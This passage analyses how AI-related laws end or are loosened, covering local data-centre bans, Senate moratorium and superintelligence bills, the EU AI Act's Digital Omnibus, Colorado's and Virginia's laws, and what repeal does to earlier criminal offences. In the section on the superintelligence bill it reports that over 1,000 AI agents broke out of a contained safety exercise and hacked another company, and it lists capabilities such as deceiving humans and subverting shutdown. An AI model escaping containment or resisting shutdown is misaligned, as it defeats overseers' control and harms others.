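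That was deliberate. José Sanchez, a council member, said the public vote made the ban more durable than a council ordinance could, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Monterey Park Votes to Permanently Ban Data Centers* (2026). Lifting it would take only a simple majority, but someone would have to get the question onto a ballot and persuade a city where 88% of voters had backed the ban. HMC Capital, the investment company that had wanted to build there, withdrew its application in April, according to The Real Deal's *Monterey Park voters reject data center development* (2026).

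Permanent local bans were still unusual in September 2026. Niemeyer cites a National League of Cities tracker that counted only a dozen enacted that year, while many communities had chosen moratoria. The comparison may make moratoria look more temporary than they are, because many had not yet expired and some of those cities could still adopt permanent bans when they do. Reno's moratorium, for example, lasts until 31 August 2027 or until the city adopts adequate regulations, according to the City of Reno's *Data Center Text Amendment and Moratorium*.

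### The Senate bill: an end that Congress must enact

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214; U.S. Senate, 2026) on 25 March 2026, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez joined Sanders in proposing the national pause, and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles energy, later endorsed a federal moratorium. Long and Webb reported in July that the idea had not yet gained broad support among congressional Democrats. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who co-chairs a House commission on AI, said a blanket halt would "hand AI over to China". The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

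The federal bill is broader than the state orders. It covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", which it does not define. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. The bill would ban building such data centres, including those already under construction, and upgrading existing ones from the day it became law.

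Because it bans upgrades, the bill comes closer to a moratorium on training capacity than any of the enacted measures. Existing sites could keep training models, but their owners could not replace old chips with faster ones if that counts as "upgrading", a word the bill does not define either. The bill sets no fine or prison term for building in violation of it, though the Secretary of Energy could use subpoenas and inspections to check compliance and could make future permits depend on compliance.

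Section 3(b) sets out how the moratorium would end. Construction could resume only when Congress had met two requirements. First, it would have to enact one or more laws that "ensure" a list of aims. Second, a provision in those laws would have to expressly terminate the moratorium. Some of the aims are much easier to check than others:

| Aim that the later laws must ensure | What someone could check | What is left to judgement |
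|---|---|---|
| The federal government approves AI products before release | Whether the law requires approval | Whether approved products threaten "the future of humanity" |
| AI's economic gains benefit workers | Whether Congress has passed policies on job losses and sharing wealth | How many job losses, and how little sharing, would count as failure |
| New data centres do not raise electricity bills | Prices before and after | How much of a rise one data centre caused |
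| They do not worsen climate change or harm the environment | Emissions and water use | Whether any harm at all is acceptable |
| Affected communities can approve or reject them | Whether residents or their representatives get a decision | How far away a community can be and still count as affected |
| They receive no government subsidy | Grants and tax breaks | Whether a tax break open to every business counts |
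| They create union jobs with strong labour standards | Wages, apprenticeships and labour agreements | How strong the standards must be |

The subsidy aim is probably the easiest to measure, and the bill already calls for certification that each data centre has used no subsidies. The environmental aim may be impossible to meet if officials read it literally, because almost any large building does some harm to its surroundings.

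The last five aims also pose a timing problem, because they concern data centres that companies build or upgrade after the moratorium ends. Nobody could observe those data centres' effects on electricity bills or the climate while the moratorium was in force. Anyone checking whether Congress had met the condition would therefore have to judge the new laws by what they were meant to achieve, and even a strict law against higher bills cannot guarantee that bills will not rise.

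The list does not bind Congress. A later Congress could pass a one-sentence law ending the moratorium that did not mention workers, utility bills or product approval. That law would fail the first requirement in section 3(b), but a court would almost certainly hold that the moratorium was over, because one Congress cannot bind the next and courts normally follow the later of two conflicting statutes. If Congress instead enacted every aim on the list but left out the sentence terminating the moratorium, construction would still be illegal.

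So only the express termination would have legal effect, and the list of aims mainly serves a political purpose. Opponents can see from it what the bill's supporters want in return for ending the moratorium, and supporters can cite it to call an early repeal a broken promise. A president who wanted construction to resume could not do as Abbott's office did with ERCOT's review and declare the aims fulfilled, and the bill gives no agency or panel the power to certify them. Ending the moratorium would take another federal statute, just as it would for an ordinary ban with no end date.

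The conditions could even make that exit harder. A Congress that followed the list would have to settle product approval, job losses, wealth sharing, energy prices and union labour before building could resume, and members who supported ending the moratorium might disagree about any of these. Those who disliked the whole list would do better to propose a repeal without conditions, but that would still need 60 votes in the Senate.

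The list would directly constrain one official, the Secretary of Commerce. Section 4 would require the secretary to prohibit exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or running AI models at scale, to any country without laws "comparable" to those on the list. The secretary would have to compare foreign laws with American ones that Congress might not yet have written. Section 3(b) expressly ends only the moratorium on construction, and section 4 has no end date. Unless Congress also repealed the export controls, American companies could resume building data centres but still could not export the same chips to countries without comparable laws.

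## AI statutes delayed, narrowed or replaced: the EU, Colorado and Virginia

Under the Senate's data-centre bill, only another statute could end the moratorium. Legislators in the European Union, Colorado and Virginia have loosened AI laws by passing new ones. The EU postponed its main duties on high-risk AI six days before they were due to apply. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before any company had to comply with it. Virginia passed a law letting local police use facial recognition again less than ten months after its restriction took effect. None of the original laws capped the size of model a company could train, so they are only indirect evidence of how legislators would treat a training moratorium.

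### Two ways to amend the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Article 5 prohibits a short list of practices, including some kinds of harmful manipulation and, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Annex III lists uses that are lawful but "high-risk", such as software that screens job applicants. Companies that build or use these systems must meet requirements such as those on risk management, data quality and human oversight.

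The European Commission, the EU's executive, must review both lists every year. Its first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), explains that only legislation agreed by the European Parliament and the Council can change Article 5.

The Commission can change Annex III by a delegated act, a rule it makes under a power that Parliament and the Council have given it. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 7*, to take job-screening software off the list, for example, the Commission would have to show that the software no longer posed significant risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection in EU law. The removal would take effect unless Parliament or the Council objected within three months, a period either could extend by another three.

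If Parliament and the Council do nothing, a prohibition in Article 5 stays in place, but a high-risk use comes off the list if the Commission has adopted a delegated act to remove it. The Commission's power to adopt these acts renews automatically every five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension. Either can revoke the power at any time, but delegated acts already in force would remain valid.

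The quicker route may not be available yet, because Article 7 is in the part of the Act that legislators postponed in 2026. The Future of Life Institute gives 2 December 2027 as the date Article 7 starts to apply.

A company that breaches Article 5 of the EU AI Act faces an administrative fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*. The Act doesn't make a breach a crime, though member states may set criminal penalties.

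The Commission's method for reviewing the AI Act's list of prohibited practices in Article 5 favours additions. The Commission looks for harmful new practices that the list does not cover, and then for gaps that other EU laws leave open. It has no test for deciding that an existing prohibition has become unnecessary. Its public consultation drew 547 responses. Slightly more than 10% proposed new prohibitions, and most did not ask the Commission to remove any. But the Commission counted respondents who skipped the question as satisfied with the list, which weakens the result as evidence of support.

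### The Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties came under pressure partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the Act. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). They published the first of these standards in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

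On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the high-risk duties would start six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available. They would start no later than 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Commission had proposed that the duties could start early if it declared the standards ready. Parliament and the Council dropped that condition and fixed the two latest dates in the proposal. This gave companies more certainty and the longest delay the Commission had proposed. Moving the dates in either direction now requires another law.

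Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, after what Mondaq's *Recent Amendments to the EU AI Act* describes as sustained pressure from European industry. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council followed on 29 June, as Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* records, and the law entered into force on 27 July. Had the two institutions missed 2 August, the Annex III duties would have started by default without the standards. The main changes to the timetable were:

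| Obligation | Earlier date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Each member state to have a supervised testing scheme for new AI systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

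Postponing duties relaxes a law even though they remain in the statute, and some of the effects are permanent. The Act generally exempts a high-risk system that was on the market before the duties start, unless its design later changes significantly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, explains that selling one unit in time is enough to cover later units of the same type and model. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it for years without meeting the high-risk duties, whereas under the old date the tool would have had to comply from the start. Providers and users of systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 whatever the date of sale.

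The Omnibus also narrowed the duties. AI that only assists users or optimises a product's performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Machinery moved from the Act's main high-risk regime to the EU's machinery law, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by August 2028. By August 2027, the Commission must also adopt delegated acts limiting high-risk duties where other product laws already protect people equally well.

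One of the relaxed duties, already in force since February 2025, required companies to ensure that staff working with AI had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Companies now have to "take measures to support" AI literacy, and the new text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds that they need not guarantee any particular level.

Legislators kept every prohibition in Article 5 and added two. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A provider breaches these prohibitions by releasing a system designed to produce such material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly produces it and lacks adequate safeguards. The official text says that the prohibitions should not stop providers from developing the technical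 capability, so they restrict release and use but not training.

Commentators disagree about whether the package amounts to deregulation. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels has only given itself more time. She wanted the duties reduced because she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. If many legislators come to agree with her before December 2027, the postponement will have given them time to repeal duties before they ever apply to Annex III systems.

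### Colorado: a law that never took effect

Colorado's legislature first postponed the duties in its AI law, then repealed them. Governor Jared Polis signed the law in May 2024. It covered AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and housing, and required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. It also called for risk-management programmes and impact assessments, and gave consumers rights to notice, correction and appeal. Polis had reservations from the start and asked legislators to revisit the law before it was due to take effect in February 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

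Colorado legislators could not agree on amendments in the regular session of 2025. Polis then called a special session, partly to deal with the AI law, but attempts to amend its substance failed again, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Although legislators still disagreed about what the law should require, they agreed to delay its start to 30 June 2026.

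xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had sued to block Colorado's AI law, and on 24 April 2026 the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. LawFuel reports that this was the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law. The department argued that the law's diversity provisions violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by treating people differently according to protected characteristics. On 27 April a federal magistrate judge granted a joint motion to suspend enforcement until the court had dealt with xAI's request for an injunction. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce the law that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

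Others besides federal officials and xAI pressed for change. Lowenstein Sandler mentions heavy criticism from industry, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) says a bipartisan legislative committee recommended the changes that the legislature adopted. Goodwin also lists the EU's agreement to delay its AI Act among the events that led to the committee. That seems unlikely, because negotiators reached the deal only a week before Polis signed Colorado's new law.

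The replacement, SB 26-189, passed the House by 57 votes to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1. Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, 47 days before the old law was due to take effect. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments but keeps duties on transparency, disclosure and record-keeping. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

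The new law applies where automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision about a consumer. According to Particle's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*, the main duties of businesses that use it are to give notice beforehand, keep records for three years, explain individual decisions, and provide for correction and human review. Most of these duties help a person find out about a decision and challenge it. The 2024 law would also have made companies look for discrimination before anyone complained. EPIC, a privacy group, objects that the legislature removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

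Colorado repealed its 2024 law before it took effect, so the attorney general has no past violations to pursue. The replacement is due to apply from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. Even if it starts on time, no company will have had to comply with either law in the more than two and a half years since Polis signed the first one.

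### Virginia: a restriction reversed within a year

Virginia's 2021 law barred local and campus police from buying or using facial recognition unless the legislature expressly authorised it. It did not cover the State Police. BillSponsor's *Virginia House Bill 2031* (2021) records a House vote of 99 to 1 to adopt the measure, which took effect as planned that July.

By the following March both chambers had voted to lift Virginia's facial recognition ban. Supporters of the new bill, SB 741, saw the ban as temporary, according to Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned*. The ban's exception for express authorisation gave them some basis for that view.

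SB 741 became law on 27 April 2022. *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022), by the Security Industry Association, a trade group that favoured the change, gives the votes by party. The bill was supported by 31 Republicans and 23 Democrats in the House, and by 11 Republicans and 16 Democrats in the Senate. The 54 House votes were enough to undo a restriction that 99 members had supported a year earlier. Republicans had won the House and the governorship in between, but the new majority passed the bill with Democratic support, including more than half of the Senate votes in favour.

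Police got the technology back under conditions:

- They may use it only for authorised purposes, such as identifying someone they reasonably suspect of a crime, as Insurance Journal's *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022) reported.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, must have evaluated the software, which needs an accuracy score of at least 98%, according to Plural's *SB 741* (2022).
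- Vendors must supply independent assessments every year, under the Code of Virginia, which also addresses differences in performance by race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender.
- A local department must publish its policy before using the technology in an investigation, according to the enacted text in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2022).
- That policy must meet or exceed the standards of a State Police model, as the Daily Herald reported.

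The State Police had until 1 January 2023 to publish the model policy, so a department that wanted to adopt it might not have been able to resume using facial recognition as soon as the law allowed.

Opponents thought the conditions were too weak. The ACLU of Virginia objected that police would need no warrant and would face "little to no meaningful oversight". Marcia Price, a Democratic delegate, cited Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police arrested after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifting suspect, according to Insurance Journal (2022). The accuracy requirement partly addresses that objection, but software that scores well in testing can still mismatch a blurred security-camera image like the one investigators used in Williams's case.

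### Does it matter whether a rule already applies?

The EU and Colorado cases suggest that a duty is easiest to loosen before it takes effect. Companies can point to the cost of compliance, while the people the duty would protect have not yet benefited from it and may not know they stand to lose anything. Legislators can also postpone a duty without saying it was a mistake. Some companies may have prepared early and preferred the original date, but they were evidently too few or not determined enough to prevent either delay.

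A future start date also gives a statute's opponents a deadline, which they don't have once an ordinary statute is in force. Legislators in Europe and the United States acted before the start dates arrived. In Colorado, the court had already suspended enforcement, which was a further safeguard against an unwanted start.

However, Virginia's restriction and the EU's original duty on AI literacy did not last, even though both were in force. Article 5 has lasted better, but it has hardly been tested. Its prohibitions had applied for less than 18 months when the Omnibus became law, and the rules on enforcing them did not apply until August 2026. Few respondents to the Commission's consultation seem to have wanted the prohibited practices made legal again.

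Demand for the restricted activity probably explains more of the difference. Virginia's police were a recognised public service with a use for facial recognition, and legislators could let them resume using it with added safeguards. Opponents of a ban on training large AI models would have far more money than Virginia's police departments, and they too would want to resume what they had been doing. On this evidence, such a ban would gain only limited protection from having taken effect.

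A limit on AI training would be easier to postpone if it started well after enactment. The Senate data-centre bill would take effect on the day it became law, so there would be no time to postpone it before it started. A training compute limit that began two years after enactment could be delayed during those two years, especially if regulators first had to agree on how to count computing operations. If that standard were late, developers could ask for more time without opposing the limit itself, and any large model they finished training before the new date might be permanently exempt.

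## Criminal bans on building AI systems, and what repeal does to them

None of the AI laws that legislators loosened in the EU, Colorado and Virginia made it a crime to build a powerful AI model. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), which could send AI developers to prison for up to 20 years. If Congress passed the bill and later repealed it, the banned work would become legal again. But repeal would not automatically protect people who had already broken the law, and it could not bring back a company the government had dissolved.

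### What the bill prohibits

The sponsors announced the bill on 3 September and released its text on 23 September. Their announcement referred to a safety exercise that had gone wrong. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents broke out of the environment meant to contain them and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the text defines this as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had set a lower threshold, which included systems that only matched human performance across a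 broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so.

The ban also covers systems that fall short of superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the text lists six "precursor" characteristics and bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of them, even if a company uses it only internally. The first characteristic is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), others include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

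Reason, which is critical of the bill, argues that this list would outlaw the leading models already in use. That seems right, since the sponsors described today's models in their press release as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Many smaller systems probably would fall outside the ban, but the largest developers would have trouble showing that theirs do.

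Violators would face up to 20 years in prison in some cases, as Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which generally means forced dissolution. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, likens the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The criminal penalties also apply to reckless violations, so a developer who trained a model knowing that it might well show a listed characteristic could be guilty without intending that result.

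Fortune considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Like Sanders's data-centre bill, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. In the next Congress, Casar wants to follow it with a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thinks some Republicans might support that. The current bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

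### How the pause and the ban would end

The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained on 10^25 or more computing operations. The pause would start at once. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to Stan.

Before that could happen, the president would have to nominate a secretary, the Senate confirm the nominee, Congress provide money, and the department write its rules, normally after taking public comments. If any of them failed to act, the pause would probably continue. Such inaction has delayed new agencies before. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013, because Republican senators wanted changes to the agency first.

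A president who disliked the pause could shorten it by staffing the department quickly and having it issue permissive rules. Because "fully staffed" is a loose test, an official could declare that a department of 200 people met it. Governor Abbott had similar discretion over the permit halt in Texas.

Developers would have less freedom after the pause than before it. A company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call, companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. The ban on precursor characteristics would stay in force too. Suppose a company is halfway through training a large model when the bill becomes law, and the department issues its rules 18 months later. The company could then apply for a charter, but if the finished model could automate AI research,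 completing it would still be a crime.

The sponsors call the ban on superintelligence permanent, and their summary gives no condition for ending it, so Congress would have to repeal or amend it unless a court struck it down. The department could interpret the ban narrowly, for example by setting difficult tests for whether a system beats humans in "most domains". But courts would decide what the offence covers, so a developer who relied on a lenient official reading would be taking a risk.

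In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for an AI agency, opposes the bill because its ban is both permanent and unilateral. He could accept a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, while people work out better ideas about regulation and alignment.

Each half of that objection has an answer. Under a permanent ban, a future Congress would have to vote before anyone could legally build superintelligence, whereas a temporary ban could lapse without a vote. This is a good reason to prefer permanence if building superintelligence too early would be irreversible, but a weak one if the main danger is that a mistaken law will outlive its purpose. As for the ban being unilateral, the bill directs the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence. If the government secured them, repealing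 the American statute would not release the United States from those agreements.

### What repeal could restore

Repeal would make the work legal again. A company that had merely stopped training could start again with its remaining staff, data and computers.

Repealing a criminal ban would not restore a company that had been dissolved under it. The company's assets and contracts would be gone, and its founders would need to raise money and hire staff for a new one. Even a company that was never ordered to dissolve may not recover when a legal judgment is reversed. A jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002 over its destruction of documents about Enron, and the firm gave up auditing public companies that August. By the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in May 2005, Andersen's clients and staff had gone elsewhere, and only about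 200 of its roughly 28,000 employees in the United States were left.

A developer may find a destroyed model easier to replace than a dissolved company. Destroying a model means deleting every copy of its weights, which US regulators have required before. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission had Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial recognition models that it had trained on users' pictures. A developer that still had its data and code could train a similar model after repeal. At the bill's threshold of 10^25 operations, and assuming 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips that each perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the training time would be:

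10^25 ÷ (10^4 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

A superintelligent model would probably need far more computing than that. The new model would also differ somewhat from the old one, because training involves random choices, and research that depended on the original weights would be hard to repeat.

The government could keep more options open by storing a banned model securely instead of deleting it. The sponsors chose destruction for superintelligence, which makes sense on their view of the danger, because someone could steal a stored model or order its use. Storage looks better if officials might misclassify a harmless research model. The sponsors' summary partly allows for this by having the department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, separately from the destruction of superintelligence. A developer might get to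 keep a model after removing the dangerous capability, although nobody can yet reliably prove that such a capability is gone.

### S. 2938: daily fines and a seven-year programme

An earlier Senate bill relies on fines. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025. The bill would require the Secretary of Energy to set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI systems, and would bar anyone from deploying such a system without complying with the programme's requirements.

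According to Congress Docket, the penalty is at least $1 million a day, and the programme would include classified testing, attempts by expert teams to break a system's safeguards, and work on developing containment protocols. The bill restricts deployment, so a company could train a model and keep it while the evaluation went on.

A company that deployed a system for 30 days in violation of the bill would owe at least $30 million. Withdrawing the system would stop the fine from growing, and the company would still own the model. Congress could later refund the fine if it decided the fine had been a mistake, but it could not give back years spent in prison.

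The evaluation programme would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The duty to comply would presumably end with it. By contrast, the ban in the Sanders and Casar bill would continue if Congress did nothing.

The seven-year testing programme in S. 2938 could still lead to permanent restrictions. The Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for a permanent framework within 360 days of enactment and update it every year. The programme would also propose options for government oversight, so Congress would have drafts ready if it wanted to replace the programme with something stricter. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse in January 2027 unless it does.

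### Narrower offences in Britain and Tennessee

Legislators have also drafted offences based on what an AI system is made to do, whatever its general ability. The British government included one in its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025. The offence covers anyone who makes, adapts, possesses, supplies or offers to supply an AI tool made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images, and the maximum penalty is five years in prison. A general image generator is not covered merely because a criminal could misuse it. The bill also protects people who need to handle such a tool for purposes such as investigating crime.

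The House of Commons passed the bill in June 2025. In November, while the bill was in the House of Lords, the government proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection groups such as the Internet Watch Foundation to test whether models could produce child abuse images. Making such an image was already a crime in Britain, so a developer that ran this test risked committing an offence.

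This is a licensing exception, a power to permit particular people or projects to do what the law otherwise prohibits. Embryo research law also relies on one. Ministers could widen or narrow the permission as testing methods changed, without asking Parliament to repeal the offence. Repeal is hard to imagine, since no lawful industry wants to make these tools.

Tennessee's Senate Bill 1493 was aimed at much more common products. Senator Becky Massey, a Republican, filed it in December 2025 for the 2026 session. As filed, it would make it a crime to knowingly train an AI system to encourage suicide, provide emotional support through open-ended conversation, or simulate a human being. The offence would be a Class A felony, like second-degree murder, and Tennessee's sentencing law sets a range of 15 to 60 years for that class.

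Developers train many general-purpose chatbots to respond supportively when a user is upset, and a prosecutor could argue that this is knowingly training a system to provide emotional support. A law this broad would give large companies a strong reason to seek repeal or an amendment, whereas nobody has such a reason in the British case. But a developer who received even the minimum sentence in the law's first year could still be in prison a decade after the legislature narrowed the law.

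### What repeal does to earlier offences

Whether the developer stays in prison, or goes to trial at all, depends on how the legal system treats offences committed under a law that has since been repealed. Under the traditional common-law rule, repealing a criminal statute ended every prosecution that had not reached a final judgment, so offenders could go free because a legislature had forgotten to deal with pending cases.

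Congress reversed that default in 1871 with a general savings clause, now section 109 of title 1 of the US Code. Under this clause, repealing a federal statute does not cancel penalties already incurred "unless the repealing Act shall so expressly provide". Since 1944 the same rule has applied to temporary statutes that expire. A criminal AI ban with a sunset clause would therefore stop applying to new conduct after its end date, but expiry alone would not excuse earlier offences.

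Prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges for a federal crime. If a developer broke an AI ban in March 2029 and Congress repealed it that July, the government could usually still bring charges until March 2034.

When Congress repeals a criminal ban, it can also release people who have already broken it, and it may not need to say so expressly. In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court considered a 2010 law that reduced the penalties for crack cocaine offences without saying whether the lower penalties covered people who had offended before it passed but had not yet been sentenced. The Court held, by five votes to four, that they did, inferring this from the rest of the law. Relying on such an inference would still be risky for an AI developer, and one clear sentence in the repeal would settle the matter.

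The end of alcohol prohibition produced a different result. In *United States v. Chambers* (1934), two men in North Carolina faced federal charges for possessing and transporting liquor. One had pleaded guilty but was awaiting sentence when the states ratified the Twenty-first Amendment on 5 December 1933. The Supreme Court held that neither prosecution could continue. The savings clause preserves penalties when Congress repeals its own law, but here the people had removed the constitutional power behind the law, and Congress could not continue a prosecution without that power. The Court did not decide what should happen to people whose convictions were already final.

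*Chambers* would matter little to the repeal of an AI ban passed as an ordinary statute. A repeal that did not mention people already in prison would not help them, but a successful constitutional challenge to the ban could, because the Supreme Court held in *Ex parte Siebold* (1879) that a conviction under an unconstitutional law is void.

Much of continental Europe applies the milder law by default. The European Court of Human Rights adopted this principle in *Scoppola v. Italy (No. 2)* (2009), holding that if the law changes between the offence and the final judgment, judges must apply the version most favourable to the defendant. Italian courts had given a man convicted of murder a life sentence, although a law in force for part of that period had set 30 years for his case. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also gives a defendant the benefit of a later, lighter penalty.

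National codes apply the idea to full repeal. Under Italy's criminal code, nobody may be punished for an act that a later law no longer treats as a crime, and anyone already serving a sentence for it must be released. Germany's code requires judges to apply the mildest version of the law in force before their decision, but it does not automatically end a sentence that has become final.

Both codes make an exception for criminal laws written to last a limited time. People who broke such a law while it applied can still be punished after it expires. Otherwise offenders could delay their trials until the law ran out, and people would have little reason to obey it in its last months. In Italy or Germany, a developer who violated an open-ended criminal ban on building AI systems would therefore be safer after its repeal than one who violated a two-year moratorium after it expired.

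Britain belongs to the European Convention on Human Rights but also has a savings clause in the Interpretation Act 1978. Under it, people normally remain liable for offences they committed before a law was repealed or, if the law was temporary, before it expired. A defendant might invoke *Scoppola*, which concerned a lighter sentence, but could not count on British judges extending it to a complete repeal.

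Which rule is fairer to AI developers depends on why the ban ended. Suppose researchers find a way to make a type of model safe, and the legislature then legalises training it. Someone who trained such a model during the ban, without the safeguard, took the risk the law was meant to prevent, and a savings clause lets the state punish them for it. If the legislature instead concludes that the models were never dangerous, a prison sentence for training one is much harder to justify.

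### A developer charged one month before repeal

Suppose a developer trains a prohibited model in March 2029. Prosecutors bring charges on 1 June, the ban ends on 1 July, and the trial has not yet started. The outcome depends on the country and on how the ban ended:

| Where | How the ban ended | What happens to the case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Congress repealed it and did not mention earlier offences | The prosecution continues, with the original maximum sentence |
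| United States | Congress repealed it and expressly released earlier offenders | The prosecution ends |
| United States | A constitutional amendment removed the power to impose the ban | The prosecution ends, as in *Chambers* |
| Italy or Germany | The legislature repealed a ban that had no end date | The court cannot punish the developer |
| Italy or Germany | A time-limited ban expired | The prosecution can continue unless the law says otherwise |
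| Britain | Parliament repealed it and did not mention earlier offences | The prosecution can continue, though the developer could raise a human rights argument |

In the first case, a competitor could legally start training the same kind of model on 2 July, while the first developer still faced up to 20 years in prison under a ban like the one in the Sanders and Casar bill. If the developer's company were also on trial, a court could order it dissolved after the ban had ended.

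Congress might also reinstate the ban later. The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so the government could not punish a developer for training a model while training was legal. But the Sanders and Casar bill prohibits possession as well as training. If Congress passed it again, a developer who kept the model after the new law took effect could be guilty of possessing it.

### Non-enforcement and pardon

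A president who cannot get a ban repealed can tell prosecutors not to enforce it. This is quick, but it gives developers little security because the conduct remains illegal. In August 2013 the US Justice Department advised federal prosecutors to give low priority to most marijuana cases in states that had legalised and regulated the drug. Attorney General Jeff Sessions withdrew that guidance in January 2018. A company that trained a prohibited model under a similar policy could face charges under the next administration if the five-year statute of limitations had not expired.

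TikTok's case suggests that a president's order not to enforce a ban may not be enough to reassure companies. A 2024 law barred app stores from distributing the app from 19 January 2025 unless its Chinese owner sold it. On 20 January, Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, a period he later extended several times. Apple and Google still kept TikTok out of their US app stores until 13 February, when they had received written assurances from the attorney general. They risked only civil penalties, though very large ones. Engineers who risked prison would probably want at least as much reassurance, and investors might not fund a long training project if their protection depended on a letter that the next attorney general could withdraw.

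A pardon protects an individual better. Once the person has accepted it, a later president cannot normally take it back. The Supreme Court accepted in *Ex parte Garland* (1866) that the president can pardon a federal offence at any time after somebody commits it, even before charges. Presidents can also pardon whole groups, as Jimmy Carter did on his first full day in office in January 1977, when he pardoned people who had evaded the draft during the Vietnam War. A president could do the same for everyone who had broken an AI ban up to a certain date.

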